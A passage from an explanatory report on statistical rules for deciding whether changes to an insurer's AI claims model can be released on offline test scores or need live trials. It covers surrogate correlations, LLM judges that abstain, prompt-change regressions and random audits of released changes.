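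He illustrates the rule with an invented customer support agent, whose outcome is the share of customers' problems it really solves. Past changes raised the test score by 0.5 points on average and the outcome by 0.05 points. From the spread of the past results, the expected gain in the outcome for a test gain of x points is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5).

If a change gains one point on the test, its expected gain in the outcome is about 0.10 points. Actual gains vary around the expected gain with a standard deviation of 0.216 points, so the expected gain is 0.45 standard deviations above zero. Assuming a normal distribution, the change has a 33% chance of not helping, so it needs a trial. The chance of not helping falls to 10% at a test gain of 2.94 points, where the expected gain is 1.28 standard deviations above zero.

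| Gain on the test | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 points or more | Release | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and 2.94 points | Live trial | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Reject | 6% |

Most released changes score gains well above the threshold, so only about 5% of them would fail to help. The threshold rises when the test is less precise or less closely related to the outcome. If the noise in the test gain doubled, the threshold would rise to 5.18 points.

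The rule assumes a normal distribution and that past changes are a good guide to the next one. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden group in which the test predicted the outcome poorly. About 26% of the released changes failed to help, while the target was at most 10%.

The rule also gives tiny and large harms the same weight, because it depends only on whether the outcome gets better or worse. An insurer would want a separate limit on serious harms, such as payments into a fraudster's account.

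### How noise hides a real link

To use the rule, the insurer has to estimate how closely test gains and outcome gains are related. A common measure is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcome gains that a straight-line prediction from test gains explains.

Random error in the measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the real test gains have a variance of 4, and measuring them on a limited number of cases adds a variance of 1. Real differences therefore make up 4/5, or 0.8, of the variance in the measured test gains. The real outcome gains have a variance of 0.09, and the live trials add another 0.09 of noise, which makes that share 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the insurer will see

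0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

An insurer that didn't know that noise lowers the measured correlation might abandon a useful test. It can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to noise from each measured variance before calculating the correlation. Here the measured variances are 5 and 0.18, and subtracting 1 and 0.09 gives the true variances of 4 and 0.09 and the true correlation of 0.6.

The correction works well on average but can be far off in a single record. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measurements. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53, but the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

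Two common practices can make a weak test look strong even after the correction. The first is to run live trials only on changes that have already passed an informal check, as Nubank did. The recorded test gains then cover a narrow range, and subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the record contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this made a true squared correlation of 0.6 appear to be 1. The second is to calculate the test score and the outcome from the same cases, so the same random errors affect both. To avoid this, the insurer should use separate claims for the test and the trial.

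### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a media site that ran thousands of experiments comparing headlines for the same article. He used 183 headline changes, each from a different experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

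Both measurements were fairly precise, with real differences making up 93% of the variance in the test gains and 74% of the variance in the click rates. Yet the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. A headline needed to gain 134 points to be released without a live trial, but the scale ends at 100, so the rule sent all 183 changes to a trial.

The result is weak evidence of how well a judge's scores would predict the outcomes of insurance decisions. The judge rated clarity, but people may click on a headline because it withholds something, so a weak relationship between its scores and clicks is unsurprising. Clicks also arrive within hours or days and a bad headline does little harm, whereas a wrongful refusal can leave someone without an income for months. The useful finding for the insurer is that the rule released nothing when the test had no proven link to the outcome.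 The insurer could also measure the wrong thing if its judge rated how clear an explanation was and the outcome was whether the payment was valid.

### Judges that abstain

An AI judge might predict trial results more accurately if it answered only when confident. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. Dooskin showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of two versions of a web page and had it vote 16 to 20 times on which had won a real trial.

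When the judge had to predict every result, its agreement with the recorded winners of 330 trials, corrected for chance, was 0.14 (Cohen's kappa). But nearly half of those winners came from trials without statistically significant results. On the significant results, kappa was 0.11, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.26, so the judge may have predicted no better than chance.

The judge then abstained unless at least 80% of its votes went to one version. It made a prediction for 49% of the trials, and kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56). Dooskin labels this result exploratory because the company looked at four thresholds and only this one had an interval on the significant results that excluded zero.

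A planned test on 109 other trials did not confirm the improvement. It used a stricter threshold, with the judge predicting only when its votes were unanimous. The judge made 33 predictions, with a kappa of −0.10 (−0.20 to 0). It was right 76% of the time, but always choosing the new page would have been right 94% of the time. The company calls the test inconclusive because it had decided beforehand that confirming the finding would take about 140 predictions.

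The judge's confidence was repeatable. On all 31 trials where it was unanimous in two separate runs, it chose the same winner both times. Judges with different models or prompts also agreed with each other far more (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) than with the real results (about 0.2). Fifteen human practitioners often agreed with one another too, but they did no better than chance on a set of 50 trials.

For now, an insurer could use a judge's confident predictions to choose which changes to try first. It should not use them to skip a trial until a large enough test on new trials has confirmed that such predictions are right.

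### The first deployment

An insurer using a model for the first time has no past changes to learn from, so it can't estimate the relationship between test scores and outcomes that Schultzberg's rule requires. A single trial isn't enough, because one gain in each can't show whether they usually move together.

Building a record would take decades. Suppose about 5% of payments are wrongful and the insurer wants to measure a difference between two versions as precisely as in Schultzberg's example, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. It would need outcomes for about 10,600 payments under each version. Even an insurer that made 100,000 payments a year could run fewer than five such trials in that time, so 200 would take more than 40 years. A record that long would also cover several generations of models, so the early trials might be weak evidence about the latest ones.

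Simulated people don't remove the need for real outcomes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) covers experiments in which language models stand in for human participants. On data from Upworthy, the models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. Adjusting the answers with human data closed the gap, but a team trying something truly new has no such data. Persson and colleagues conclude that the necessary assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated people would be most useful.

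The insurer could instead borrow evidence from similar uses, such as past changes to a model that decides dental claims. Medical statisticians do this when one class of drugs has few trials. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (2020) compares two ways of doing so. Full borrowing assumes that the relationship between the surrogate and the final result is similar in all classes. Partial borrowing lets a class that looks different rely mainly on its own data. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups* (2022) used the partial method for treatments of bowel cancer. But a first deployment has no data of its own, so the insurer could not tell whether the relationship is different for disability claims.

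Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation between test scores and outcomes that doesn't exist within each kind. Suppose replacing the model usually raises both the test score and the outcome, while small changes to the prompt usually affect neither. Across all the changes, higher scores go with better outcomes, even if scores don't predict which prompt changes help. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation between score and outcome is zero for each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are combined. He therefore advises teams to define each kind of change in advance and never to pool them.

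Nubank's results suggest that the relationship between test scores and outcomes can vary widely even within one company. Customer satisfaction with its debt agent rose by 40 points, while failures identified by the judges fell by 3.5 points. Satisfaction with its credit limit agent rose by 4.5 points, although two types of failure fell by 15 and 11 points. The judges used different criteria for each agent, so the changes in failures are not directly comparable.

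Schultzberg's ban on pooling is the safer policy for deciding whether to release a change without a trial. Borrowed evidence is still useful for designing the test and choosing which changes to put through a trial. For those uses, the insurer should pay more attention to the range of plausible relationships than to the average, as *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* (2025) advises for treatments of Alzheimer's disease. Until the insurer has its own record, every change that could affect who gets paid should go through a live trial, or at least a shadow run with audits.

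### Random audits of released changes

If an insurer eventually has enough past changes to use the rule, it will measure outcomes only for changes that go to a live trial, not for those it releases or rejects on the test score alone. This resembles the problem of selective labels in past cases, except that here the insurer's own rule keeps it from collecting the evidence it needs to check whether the rule still works.

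The danger is greatest when staff or vendors learn how to raise the score. In Schultzberg's simulation, a team considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, changes with large test gains increasingly make the outcome worse. The team still releases about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now fail to help, about three times the promised maximum. The trials of changes with moderate gains look almost the same as before, and monitoring them detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

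The remedy is to run a live trial anyway on a random share of the changes that the rule would release. Random selection makes the results representative of all released changes. In the support example, the audited changes should improve the outcome by an average of 0.38 points, and a clearly lower average would show that the rule no longer works. When the team audited 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after 3.5 periods, and then went back to testing every change.

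The audit sample described earlier shows how often the current version is wrong. A live trial compares the current version with the previous one on similar claims to show whether the change itself helped.

Random audits suit companies that release many changes and see the results quickly. In the simulation, auditing 40% of 19 releases meant about eight audited changes per period, and detecting the problem took more than 25 audited changes. An insurer that releases three changes a year and waits a year for outcomes would need two decades to collect that many results at the same audit rate. It would do better to test every important change.

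### When the model, prompt or judge changes

Even a small change to the prompt creates a new version of the model, with no track record of its own. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how much such a change can matter. It tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with several prompts. One prompt added generic rules to the request, and another added a fuller set of general instructions. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every automatic check.

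| Task and model | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data, Llama | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Extracting data, Qwen | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from sources, Llama | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Answering from sources, Qwen | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Following instructions, Qwen | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The generic rules helped Qwen extract data but reduced its passes from 26 to 9 on the task of answering from sources. The same rules slightly raised Llama's result on that task. Qwen's total across tasks fell only from 50 to 48, so an average would have hidden its decline in answering from sources.

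The study is small and ran each case only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The models were also much weaker than current ones. The checks on source-based answers looked only for citation markers and expected words, so an answer could pass even if the source didn't support it. The large gains in data extraction came mainly from the models following a strict format. Still, Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to blame on chance, and is a good reason to rerun every test after a change that looks harmless.

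Changing the model can require changing the prompt. When Nubank moved its card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying. Adding one instruction to the prompt fixed this. Gupta and colleagues keep separate test results for each model and run the full set of tests before switching.

Some of the old version's record can still apply to the new one. If the insurer runs both versions on the same claims, their error rates on those claims can't differ by more than the share on which they decide differently. Suppose audits found that the old version was wrong on 4% of 10,000 claims, and the new version decides differently on 2% of them. The new version's error rate must then be between 2% and 6%. Specialists can narrow this range by checking only the 200 claims where the versions differ. This works for small changes, but if the versions differed on 20%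 of claims, the insurer could learn very little from the old error rate.

The table shows what an insurer can keep after each kind of change:

| What changed | What still applies | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or model | Old claims and their outcomes, and results for claims on which both versions agree | Consistency, the judge's accuracy on the new outputs, and decisions that differ |
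| The judge or rubric | The model's decisions and their outcomes | The judge's accuracy and all past test scores |
| The type of claim | Evidence about the types that remain | Performance on the new types |

When the judge changes, the insurer has to update its record of past score changes, because a three-point gain under the old judge may not mean the same as a three-point gain under the new one. If the insurer has kept the outputs from earlier trials, it can have the new judge score them again and compare the new scores with the outcomes it already knows.

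Leaving the scores unadjusted would usually make the test look less useful than it is. In Schultzberg's support example, suppose the size of the judge's measured gains varied between changes, with a standard deviation of a third of the average. The squared correlation would fall from 0.6 to about 0.54, assuming the variation is unrelated to which changes work. If a new judge were introduced at the same time as a much better model, the record could make the test look more or less useful than it is.
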